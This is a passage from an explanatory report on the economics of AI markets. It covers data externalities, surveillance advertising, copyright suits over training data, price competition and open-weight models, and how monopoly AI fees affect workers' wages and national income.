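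### The price of other people's secrets

The case for consumer ownership assumes that people who sell their data bear the resulting loss of privacy themselves. To show how little people ask for their data, Jones and Tonetti mention an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed gave up the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Much of the privacy loss in that experiment fell on the friends rather than the students.

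*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a company that wants to predict something about each user, such as her health or what she will buy. People resemble their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so one person's data improve the company's predictions about the others. This is an externality, an effect on people outside a deal. The model measures the information leaked about a user by how much it reduces the average squared error of the company's prediction.

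Suppose two sisters, Ana and Rosa, have traits with a correlation of 0.9, and the company's error about each starts at 1. Data from one sister alone would cut the error about her by 0.5 and the error about the other by 0.405. If both sell, each error falls by 0.627. Suppose also that for each unit the error about a sister falls, the company gains 1 and she loses 2.

If the sisters' traits were unrelated, each would lose 1 by selling her information, so she would ask for at least 1. It would be worth only 0.5 to the company, so nobody would sell. That is the right result, since a sale would do more harm than good.

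Because the correlation is 0.9, Ana knows that if Rosa sells, the company will learn 0.405 about her anyway. Selling her own data reveals only 0.222 more, a loss of privacy she values at 0.44, so she accepts that amount as payment. Rosa reasons the same way. The company pays each sister 0.44 for information about her that is worth 0.63 to it. Each sister loses privacy she values at 1.25, which leaves her 0.81 worse off after the payment. The company makes a profit of 0.37 on the two deals, and the three of them together are 1.25 worse off than if it had bought nothing.

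The sisters could avoid this by both refusing, because neither would sell alone for 0.44. The result depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the company can bring about the outcome it prefers. If the company had to pay Ana the full 1 to be sure she would sell, and then 0.44 to Rosa, it would spend 1.44 on information worth 1.25, so it would not buy it.

The problem remains when people value privacy differently. Suppose Rosa values hers at only 0.5 per unit. She will sell for 0.25 whatever Ana does, and the company gets information about both sisters worth 0.905. Ana, who never agreed to anything, loses 0.81 and receives nothing. The total is still negative, by about 0.16. Millions of users will usually include many people like Rosa, so this case is probably more realistic.

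In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, adding a second platform can raise or lower total welfare compared with monopoly. Users may divide between the two platforms, which can raise the price of data because each platform learns less from other people's sales. But users also get a better service when more people share a platform, so dividing them can reduce total welfare.

A tax on each sale of data would help if the tax authority knew how much each person's data revealed about everyone else, but it does not. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose a trusted intermediary that would remove whatever Rosa's data reveal about Ana before passing the data on. A data cooperative could try to do this. The intermediary would have to know how people's data are correlated and be impossible to bribe or hack, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not say how to create one.

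*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu and colleagues) finds that closing a data market can improve welfare, while *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti) finds that a ban on sales would do great harm. Jones and Tonetti emphasise what many firms can produce with the same data, and they treat privacy simply. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise what one company learns about people who did not sell their data. The benefits of sharing should weigh more for pictures of roads, and the privacy of people who did not sell should weigh more for private messages or genetic tests, where a relative's data reveal so much. Medical scans are a hard case because both concerns apply.

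### When rivals compete to watch people

The companies that hold the most personal data often earn their money from advertising. Stucke (2025), in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, argues that when AI firms earn their money this way, more competition among them can make privacy worse. Contextual advertising matches advertisements to the content around them, such as running shoes in a running magazine. Behavioural advertising chooses advertisements for each person from a record of what she does. It earns more, so a firm that refuses to track its users falls behind the firms that do.

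The British competition authority estimated that publishers earned about 70 per cent less when they could not sell personalised advertisements but their competitors could. If a law stopped everyone from tracking, publishers would presumably lose much less, because advertisers could not switch to competitors that still offered personalised advertisements. This supports Stucke's point that a rule for the whole industry could succeed where one well-meaning firm would fail.

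AI gives these firms better tools for the same business. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a shorter version of Stucke's argument, reports that Meta's AI tools increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent. Advertisers who used the tools made 7 per cent more sales or other conversions. Stucke expects future systems to read emotions from a face or voice and adjust an advertisement as the person watches. On this view, another social network like TikTok would add one more company competing to profile users and hold their attention.

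The evidence that tracking is profitable is stronger than the evidence that competition is to blame for it. Google, Meta and Amazon took 52 per cent of the world's advertising spending outside China in 2023, up from 34 per cent in 2019, so the surveillance Stucke describes grew while the market became more concentrated. His argument is also weaker for a developer that earns its money from subscriptions, because a subscriber can leave for a competitor that keeps less of her data, if she can tell which competitors do.

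Bamberger and Corren (2026) reach a similar conclusion to Stucke's, arguing that competition has failed to protect privacy and that governments should regulate privacy directly. But privacy law can strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. By mid-2025 twenty American states had passed privacy laws, and eighteen let residents opt out of profiling and targeted advertising. Stucke thinks these eighteen laws help the dominant firms, partly because the laws treat data that a firm collects itself (first-party data) differently from data it gets from others. Google can collect a great deal of data through its own search engine, maps and video site, whereas a small competitor has to buy much of its data.

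The ban in Jones and Tonetti's model also stops firms from selling data but lets each one use all of its own. Their firms are all the same size, so the ban gives none of them an advantage, but among firms of very different sizes it would favour whichever already had the most users. Stucke proposes dropping the distinction between first-party and third-party data, banning designs that trick people into consenting, and allowing behavioural advertising only for people who have opted in.

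Better-drafted laws would not remove the tension between privacy and competition. Pinto, Sokol and Zhu (2024), in *The Antitrust and Privacy Interface*, reviewed studies of how privacy laws affect competition and found the relationship more complicated than regulators often assume. *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, describes access to data as something that can both drive competition and reduce privacy. AI developers that must collect as little data as possible will have less to train on, which probably hurts newcomers more than companies with years of records.

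### Books, news and the right to copy

Much of what language models learn comes from books, journalism and other work that people made for readers, often for money. Developers get this material by using crawlers (programs that copy web pages), buying copies, downloading pirated ones or paying for licences.

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the crawlers' operators can ignore it. Owners can also add logins and other technical barriers. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and accused it of getting round such protections. Blocking does not remove copies that developers have already made, so it favours those who collected early. It is also harder for many news sites to block Google, because they depend on its search engine for readers.

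American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 128 US copyright lawsuits against AI companies by 19 July 2026 in its *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026). The Columbia Journalism Review reported that publishers have also sued in other countries, including Brazil, Canada and India.

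Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the rulings that two federal judges in California made on language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by authors, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but building a general library from pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and according to Mills, the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not produced the evidence they needed.

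The Third Circuit issued the first appeal decision on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions with short summaries called headnotes. Ross, a start-up, used the headnotes to train a search engine that would find relevant decisions for lawyers. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

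The ruling may not reach far. Ross's product retrieved existing documents rather than writing new ones, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Lawyers still expect others to test its reasoning in the pending suits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that, as of 5 November, American courts had not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work. Much will depend on whether judges see a model's output as something new or as a substitute for the works it learned from.

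### Who can afford a licence

The Ross case looks much like the hoarding in Jones and Tonetti's model. According to Thomson Reuters, whose account appears in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, it refused Ross a licence, and Ross then got the material through another company, LegalEase. Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross could have used the court decisions it already had. Ross closed in 2021, five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

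Larger developers can pay for licences, and OpenAI and Google have made multimillion-dollar deals with Reddit, the Wall Street Journal and other owners of text. The digital rights group EFF, which believes that training is almost certainly fair use, put the market for such licences at $2.5 billion and fears that only wealthy companies will be able to take part. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equalled about 9 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the same bill would force a start-up to close.

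A flat licence fee adds to the fixed cost of training. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each made a profit of 1.1 after spending 10 on training. If copyright owners charged each of them a flat fee of 1.2, both would lose money and one would have to leave the market. The survivor would raise its price from 5.33 to 7, and users would lose 9.7. The owners would collect 1.2 instead of the 2.4 they had hoped for.

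The form of the fee can soften this. A royalty of a few per cent of revenue costs a small newcomer little, though it raises prices slightly by adding to the cost of every sale. Non-exclusive licences also matter, since an exclusive deal keeps a newspaper's archive from every developer but one. Large publishers are the most likely to get paid. A novelist with three books has little to offer a developer that needs millions of books, and negotiating with her might cost more than her licence is worth.

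If developers could train on copyrighted work for free, newcomers would avoid licensing fees, but so would Google and OpenAI, and creators would get nothing. A newspaper that loses readers to AI summaries and receives no payment for its archive will have less money for reporting, which would leave developers with less new reporting to train on. Paying for future work while keeping old work cheap would help fund creators and limit newcomers' fees, but copyright gives an author the same control over a thirty-year-old book as over a new one.

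## The view that competition will pass the gains to users

Large developers may save money by spreading training costs and pooling data, but they can keep the savings only if their customers lack better alternatives. Some writers expect several companies to offer models that do much the same work, and customers to switch between them or use several at once. On this view, rivals will cut prices towards the cost of running a model, and open-weight models will stop prices from rising again. Most of the gain will then go to people who use AI and firms that build products on it, even if only a few companies train the models.

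The idea goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction". *AI and the Economy* summarises this as new technologies, firms and products continually replacing older ones. A company with a better product may hold a monopoly for some years, but its profits attract competitors, and eventually one of them makes something better. Schumpeter thought temporary monopolies were often worth having, because the hope of monopoly profits persuades companies to pay for risky research. Some who apply the idea to AI go further and expect the leading developers to earn hardly any monopoly profit.

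### Models as a utility

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, compares the future AI market to an electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices, and most of the value going to those who use the power. He argues that developers train on much the same public text and that anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, after reportedly spending less than $6 million on training. Amodei had forecast that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and got better results by doing more training after that stage.

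Grogan also suspects that training costs were never as unavoidable as they looked, because a cloud company that sells computing to a developer it has invested in has little reason to urge the developer to spend less. He concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a "commodity trap", in which competition pushes prices down to marginal cost while fixed costs stay enormous.

The DeepSeek comparison makes Grogan's case look stronger than it is. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the figure of about $5.6 million covers the training of R1's base model and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek reported the figure itself, and later analysts doubted it. Grogan also compares the cost of matching an existing model with a forecast for the next generation. GPT-5 is better evidence that pre-training can shrink, but firms can spend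 the money they save on later stages of training. Anthropic, one of the companies supposedly in the trap, made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, though it lost money again in the third.

### How alike the models are

By mid-2026 several companies had models of similar ability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, came third on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. But benchmark scores leave out much of what customers pay for. Kimi K3 produced text less than half as fast as the two models ranked above it. Taboga adds that models differ in whether they handle speech or video, and in how cautious or talkative they are.

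Prices give a rough test of whether models are interchangeable, because a developer can't charge much more than its rivals for something buyers regard as identical. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that cheap models now match or beat the GPT-3 of 2020 at one six-hundredth of its price, while flagship models command a premium for reasoning that averages 31.5 times. Part of that premium covers the higher cost of running larger models. Models look like close substitutes for one another in work that older ones already do well, such as correcting an email. For harder work such as programming, they would become substitutes only once customers stopped caring whether they had the best model.

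Customers also have to be able to switch developers. Grogan says a company can replace one developer's model with another's in an afternoon, whereas moving its data out of a cloud service is slow and expensive. Connecting to the new model may well take an afternoon, but *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that two equally capable models can give different results in a customer's product, because the customer has tuned its instructions and safety checks to the old model.

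Using several models at once makes it easier to switch providers. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that this is common among apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models. But a firm that uses Claude for code and Gemini for video has two suppliers that do not compete for the same work. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), companies usually add providers rather than replace them, and only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed provider in a year.

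Competition can restrain prices even if most customers stay. If half of a developer's price is margin, a 10 per cent price rise reduces its profit once more than a sixth of its business goes elsewhere. The argument therefore requires only a sizeable minority of customers who watch prices and can shift work quickly.

### Price wars and fixed costs

How far rivals cut prices depends on how they compete. In the Cournot model used earlier, developers choose how much to sell. In Bertrand competition, they choose prices and everyone buys from the cheapest, so two sellers of identical products are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost.

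In the earlier example, demand was P = 12 − Q, each use cost 2 and training cost 10. The two Cournot rivals charged 5.33, and each earned 11.1 before paying for training. If one of them cuts its price to 5.30, it takes the whole market, sells 6.7 and earns 22.1, while the other earns nothing. The other then does better by charging even less, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 2. At that price, a firm that cut further would sell at a loss, and a firm that charged more would lose all its customers.

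This raises users' surplus to 50, from 12.5 under the monopolist. Total surplus is also higher, at 30 compared with 27.5, even after the cost of two training runs. But each developer has lost the 10 it spent on training. Because that cost is sunk, neither will close at once, though neither can pay for the next model. When one gives up, the other can raise its price to 7.

An investor who foresees a price war won't fund a second developer, so users end up paying the monopoly price. Anyone who expects prices to stay near marginal cost has to explain who will keep paying for training.

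In INET's *Neural network effects scaling and market structure in artificial intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra compare AI firms' thin margins in 2024 to textbook Bertrand competition, which firms could sustain only with outside money. Meta, for example, could fund Llama from its advertising revenue for as long as it thought free models helped its main business.

Developers can also avoid the price war. If their models differ, each can charge somewhat more than its rival without losing all its customers. A shortage of chips has a similar effect, because a developer gains nothing by undercutting a rival to win customers it cannot serve. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity. Differences and shortages make training affordable, but only because users pay more than marginal cost. The hopeful outcome for users is margins just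 large enough to pay for the next model.

### Open-weight models as a price cap

Open-weight models could hold margins near that level. Suppose any cloud company can run an open-weight model for 2 per use, the same as it costs to run the closed one, and users think the closed model is worth 1.5 more. Its developer can then charge at most 3.5. It sells 8.5 and earns 12.75 after running costs, which covers the training cost of 10 and leaves 2.75. If users value its lead at only 1, it can charge at most 3, earns 9 and loses money. It breaks even when the lead is worth about 1.13 and the price is 3.13, which is the average-cost price a regulator would set. But nobody sets the size of the lead, so an open-weight rival may be too far behind to limit the closed developer's price, or too close for the developer to cover its training cost.

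*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that the cap can work even if few users move, because the possibility of moving limits what a closed developer can charge. It puts the cost of running a mid-sized open-weight model on a server with eight chips at about $15,000 a month. A company that pays a closed developer far more than that for work the smaller model could do can credibly threaten to leave.

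The cap on prices depends on several companies running the same open model, because otherwise its developer can charge what it likes. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models ranked above it. Kimi K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer, so the saving was smaller than that. Taboga reports that a full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost 29 per cent less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost four times as much as with the slightly weaker Grok 4.5. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so only an operator with a large cluster could undercut Moonshot by running it.

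Somebody also has to keep training good models and giving them away. Chinese developers get some help from public investment in computing and from vouchers that lower the cost of using it, though Taboga warns against treating the low price of any particular model as a subsidy. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong soon after Kimi K3 came out. Its new shareholders may question why it gives away its models, which are the most expensive thing it makes.

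### Where the money goes next

Cheap models don't guarantee cheap products. Grogan compares AI developers to the companies that built America's railways, and their customers to Andrew Carnegie, a railway customer who grew rich making steel. He expects lasting profits in AI to go to companies with private data and years of experience in a particular field. One of his examples, a healthcare company with thirty years of patient records, could buy cheap models and still charge a lot for its product. Grogan counts this as value going to users, but the user here is the healthcare company, and its patients gain only if it also has competitors.

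Strong competition among application builders can also benefit the company that supplies them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that rent a foundation model from one provider and pay to fine-tune it with their own data. In the model, the provider's profit always rises when these firms compete harder on quality. It also rises when they compete harder on price, unless competition on quality is already strong, in which case it falls. Application builders can keep their gains more easily if they can choose between providers.

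Taboga thinks open-weight models move rents from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them. His evidence is how share prices moved around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. Nvidia fell 17 per cent after R1 in January 2025, when investors thought cheap training would reduce demand for chips, but only 4.6 per cent after Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell most after Kimi K3, by 35 and 17 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses around them, lost about 1 per cent. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused the falls, because other news also moved prices in both periods, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran in July 2026.

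The pattern fits his account of open-source software since the 1990s. Free programs such as the Linux operating system cut the price of one input, and companies that sold support, databases and cloud services around them did well. The fear about chips also proved mistaken. Cheaper AI led people to use far more of it, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

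### Firms that use AI

Whether users gain also depends on competition among the businesses that adopt AI. If only the largest supermarket can make good use of AI, it might drive the others out even if models are cheap. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) study firms of different sizes that must pay a fixed cost to use AI. They find that concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads.

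Suppose AI costs $100,000 to set up and cuts a firm's other costs by 5 per cent. A firm with costs of $10 million would save $500,000, so it adopts AI. A firm with costs of $1 million would save only $50,000, so it does not. If better AI raises the saving to 9 per cent, the small firm still does not adopt it and falls further behind. At 12 per cent it would save $120,000, so it adopts AI and catches up. Firooz and colleagues call the effect that widens the gap the AI-usage channel and the effect that lets the small firm catch up the AI-adoption channel.

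In their model, the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18 per cent of American firms used it around the start of 2026, so they expect concentration to fall. Their data fit this loosely. Between 2010 and 2018, industries that advertised more AI jobs also became more concentrated, but this link almost disappeared between 2019 and 2025.

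Lower concentration may not bring lower markups. When AI spreads because it gets cheaper, adopters keep part of the saving, so the average markup keeps rising even though customers may pay less. If AI spreads because it gets easier to set up, the average markup rises at first and falls later, as smaller firms with lower markups take a larger share of sales. Industries with more growth in AI hiring had faster-growing markups in both periods, so Firooz and colleagues think AI has spread mainly because it got cheaper.

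They also estimate that the best subsidy for firms that use AI is about 3 per cent of revenue. Firms with market power produce less than would be best for society, and the subsidy encourages them to produce more. It also raises average markups, and beyond about 3 per cent the harm from higher markups outweighs the gain in productivity. The benefit is small, at 0.35 per cent of consumption. If firms could improve AI with their own data, the best subsidy would be 4 per cent.

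The model assumes that new AI developers can enter freely until their profits only just cover the cost of entry, so it cannot show what happens if a few developers keep the price of AI high. Fewer small firms would then adopt AI, and the largest firms could keep their lead for longer.

### Four possible markets

Gahntz lays out four scenarios rather than predicting one outcome. They depend on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

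| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most, besides chip and compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application developers and companies that control distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Some application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Companies with specialist data and close ties to an industry |
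| Big AI | No | High | A few leading developers |

Grogan expects something close to Generic AI, which Gahntz likens to medicines after their patents expire. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to train them. The Bertrand problem arises here too, and the companies most likely to survive are those that can recover the cost of training from another business, such as renting out computers. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the valuations investors have put on the leading developers.

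Chip and compute providers win in all four scenarios because every model needs hardware. Even in Generic AI, European companies would still depend on American cloud services and imported chips. Competition among developers can therefore bring model prices down to cost, but that cost includes a large margin for the chip maker and the cloud company. Most of the gains would reach users only if the markets for chips and cloud services also became competitive.

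Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects something much closer to Big AI. He thinks the two developers earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid everyone for new ones. A developer could not keep outbidding others for long if its model were interchangeable with a free one, because customers would not pay enough extra to cover the higher bids. GPU rents rose in early 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI bought up capacity, which is evidence against Generic AI and Brent Crude AI unless the two companies paid for the chips mostly with investors' money.

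## The distributional objection: who pays when AI has few sellers

Economists who object to concentration on distributional grounds worry most about the workers AI replaces. These workers may lose pay and get little back through lower prices if a seller with few rivals keeps the savings from automation. If a country buys its AI from abroad, those savings may leave the country.

### A price set by wages

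Suppose a firm pays someone $30 an hour to answer customers' letters, and AI can do an hour's work at a running cost of $3. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge almost $30. At $29.90 the firm saves ten cents an hour, so it switches, but its costs and the prices its customers pay hardly change. The worker needs a new job, and the seller keeps $26.90 an hour towards training costs and profit.

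The ceiling on the price of AI will probably not stay at $30. If AI replaces many people at once, they compete for the remaining jobs, and their pay might fall to $20. A firm could then hire a person for $20, so it won't pay more than that for AI. The seller's margin falls to $17. The firm's costs fall by $10, which helps its customers if it has competitors, but the worker's pay has also fallen by $10.

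Price competition among several developers would push the fee towards $3, or slightly more to cover training, so buyers would save up to $27 an hour instead of $10.

The economist Justin Wolfers used a similar example in an interview quoted in Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*. An employer who pays a worker $500 a week would pay a monopolist $499 for an AI replacement. Even if developers competed, Wolfers added, Nvidia could collect the same money by charging more for its chips. In the example above, that would raise the running cost from $3 towards $20.

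The blog's author replies that AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them, that bottlenecks move before anyone can exploit them for long, and that Wolfers ignores how the rest of the economy adjusts. The last point is a fair reply to Wolfers's remark that one model could own nearly all of GDP. But an adjustment such as the fall in pay to $20 can limit the seller's fee and still hurt the worker.

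### The Athey and Scott Morton model

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, trace these adjustments through a whole economy. In the model, a country buys AI from a single foreign company and has two sectors, neither of which exports. Sector A represents work that AI does not change, such as care or haircuts, and employs skilled and unskilled people. Sector B has many firms selling slightly different products, each priced at a fixed percentage above cost.

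A firm in sector B that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers. One unit of its product then costs

m = s × w_S + p

where s is the hours of skilled work, w_S is the skilled wage and p is the usage fee that the AI company charges per unit. The company can also charge each firm a fixed access fee, φ, for using AI at all. Firms already pay a fixed licence fee, F, at home, which households share. New firms enter until their profits only just cover F + φ, so a higher access fee means fewer firms and less choice. National income consists of wages and licence fees, because both AI fees go abroad.

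The unskilled workers whom AI replaces all move to sector A. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall. Neither sector exports, so domestic demand limits sector B's growth, and that growth creates no new unskilled jobs.

A firm adopts AI only if it could not do better by keeping its staff. Keeping them costs more per unit, m_old = s × w_S + u × w_U, where u is the hours of unskilled work and w_U the unskilled wage, but it avoids the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton show that firms adopt as long as

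p ≤ m_old × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s × w_S

where σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. They call this limit the adoption frontier. With no access fee it becomes p ≤ u × w_U, which is the rule from the letter-answering example: the fee cannot exceed the pay of the people AI replaces. A higher access fee lowers the usage fee that firms will accept. Each firm that adopts also pushes more people into sector A and lowers their pay, which makes hiring people more attractive and limits the AI company's fees.

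A monopolist usually charges as much as the frontier allows. When it charges less, the main reason is that higher fees reduce national income, so customers buy less. This matters most when sector A needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, because national income then falls more sharply as fees rise.

### Two fees and one cap

The table applies these equations to an invented country. Skilled and unskilled workers are equally numerous, and all earn $30 an hour before AI. Households spend half their income on each sector. Each unit in sector B takes one hour of skilled work and one of unskilled work, σ is 3, and sector A can replace one kind of worker with the other fairly easily. AI costs $3 per unit to run. The country must export something to pay for its imports, so the AI company takes its fees in sector A's product, whose price stays fixed. Real income and real wages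 account for prices and the range of products available.

| Arrangement | Usage fee | Access fee, as a share of the licence fee | Supplier's profit, as a share of income before AI | Country's real income | Unskilled real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Monopolist sets both fees | $20 | 9% | 11.3% | 100.5 | 76 |
| Access fee banned | $23 | 0 | 11.2% | 102 | 77 |
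| Usage fee capped at running cost | $3 | 94% | 7.8% | 93 | 67 |
| Both fees held to running cost | $3 | 0 | 0 | 124 | 77 |

If the government bans the access fee, the monopolist raises its usage fee and loses almost nothing. If the government caps the usage fee instead, the access fee rises tenfold and half the firms in sector B close. The loss of choice hurts their former customers more than the lower prices help, and households lose half their income from licence fees. The country ends up poorer than it was without AI. Part of that loss comes from the assumption that households share the licence fees, but the shift from one fee to the other does not depend on it.

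If a cap on one fee leaves firms with some gain from adopting AI, the monopolist raises the other fee until that gain is gone. At any point on the frontier, buyers pay roughly what they would if firms still employed people at the new wages, once the loss of choice is counted as a price rise. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees, either directly or through competition. The later discussion of access by law covers the practical problems of setting such fees.

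The last row, like the model, assumes that the developer has no training costs to recover. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that limiting rents too severely might weaken the incentive to improve AI. A modest access fee that paid for training would cost the country something, but far less than the monopolist's fees.

### Double harm

Athey and Scott Morton look for cases of what they call double harm, where the workers AI replaces lose when it is cheap and lose again when a monopolist raises its price. The second loss may seem surprising, since fewer firms would adopt AI at the higher price.

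They start with a simpler model in which both products trade at fixed world prices. Suppose sector A's costs are half skilled and half unskilled pay, while sector B's are 20 per cent skilled pay, 50 per cent unskilled pay and 30 per cent AI. If the AI fee rises by 10 per cent, sector B's costs rise by 3 per cent, and it cannot raise its price. It cuts output and lays off mostly unskilled workers. For both sectors to break even again, unskilled pay must fall by 10 per cent and skilled pay must rise by 10 per cent. If sector B's shares of skilled and unskilled pay were swapped, the same fee rise would raise unskilled pay by 10 per cent.

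Whether workers are harmed by both AI and a higher fee for it depends on how the mix of workers changes as AI gets cheaper. A warehouse company might first replace its clerks and keep its planners and managers. Sector B then relies mainly on skilled staff, AI has lowered unskilled pay, and a higher fee would help unskilled workers. If AI becomes cheap enough to replace planners too, the company may be left mainly with packers. Unskilled pay may still be lower than before AI, but a higher fee now lowers it further. Without that second change, a higher fee would help anyone whom AI had harmed.

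Double harm arises more easily in Athey and Scott Morton's main model because adoption is all or nothing. A small rise in the fee does not bring back any unskilled jobs in sector B, but it raises prices there and reduces the number of firms, so the wages of unskilled workers already pushed into sector A buy less. Their pay may rise a little in dollars as skilled workers return to sector A, but usually by less than prices rise. The harm shrinks, and can turn into a gain, if sector A needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

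In the invented country, unskilled workers lose about the same whether AI is cheap or expensive. Without an access fee, their real wage is 77.3 per cent of its old level when the usage fee is $3, 78.0 per cent at $11 and 76.8 per cent at $23. Cheap AI mainly helps everyone else, and gives the government far more income to compensate unskilled workers.

### When the fees go abroad

In the letter-answering example with a single seller, the customers gain $10 an hour, the worker loses $10, and the seller earns $17. If the seller is foreign, the country gains nothing overall. If it belongs to people in the country, they have $17 more to spend or pay in tax. A foreign seller can also leave the country worse off. If a minimum wage keeps pay at $20 and the worker finds no other job, the customers still gain $10, but the worker loses $30.

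Adopting AI is sensible for each individual firm, which compares a fee with a wage and has no reason to consider how its choice affects other people's pay or whether the fee goes abroad. Athey and Scott Morton contrast AI adoption with "Dutch disease", in which an oil boom draws workers out of other industries and raises the price of local services. AI that replaces labour pushes workers into local services instead. If the profits from AI stay at home, the extra income may still raise the price of those services. If the profits go abroad, local prices may not rise, but the country has less income.

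The assumption that all fees leave the country is extreme. A British pension fund that owns shares in Alphabet gets some of the money back, and an American cloud company may pay wages and taxes in the countries where it builds data centres. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the assumption can also approximate a country that owns its AI companies but where only a few people receive the profits. It approximates total income poorly in that case, because the owners' income still counts and the government can tax it, but it is a better approximation for the people who receive none of the profits.

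The fees may also rise. If a country stops training people for work that AI does, it may lose the skills, suppliers and organisations needed to do that work without AI. In the example, the alternative to AI might then cost $50 an hour instead of $20, and a monopolist could raise its fee to match. Athey and Scott Morton leave this question for future research, along with whether control over data or local markets could help a small country bargain. Open-weight models would also help, if they remain good enough to be a real alternative. Athey, a former chief economist at the US Department of Justice, has warned of "riots" if competition authorities fail to make sure that consumers benefit from AI, according to MLex's *Former US DOJ economist Athey warns of 'riots'*.

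### Tucker's comment

Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, was the paper's discussant, and her reply, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025), appears in the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. She explained her argument on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (October 2025). In her view, whether to fear a "double whammy", in which people lose their jobs and a monopolist takes the gains, depends on how AI companies make their money. That fear seems to depend on everyone paying a monthly subscription whose price can rise without limit.

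Economists have wrongly predicted the effects of market concentration before. In the late 1990s many worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a place in its browser's menu of "channels", and that the cost would leave only a few large producers of online content. The channels soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead.

Tucker describes three possible ways AI could be paid for. If it is sold by subscription, the danger is ordinary monopoly pricing, so economists should look for switching costs and barriers to entry. If advertisers pay, she is fairly optimistic, because most people tolerate advertisements and some find them useful. If firms buy most AI services, the result depends on how much competition exists among AI sellers and among the firms that buy from them.

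Her point is strongest for chatbots that people use at home, where a free, ad-funded service could not charge users a monopoly price, though it would raise the privacy problems that Stucke describes. It is weaker against Athey and Scott Morton's model, which explicitly concerns sales to businesses, the last of her three futures. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI will probably pay by use, and advertisers have little reason to fund that service. The adoption frontier does, however, cap the fees in the model.

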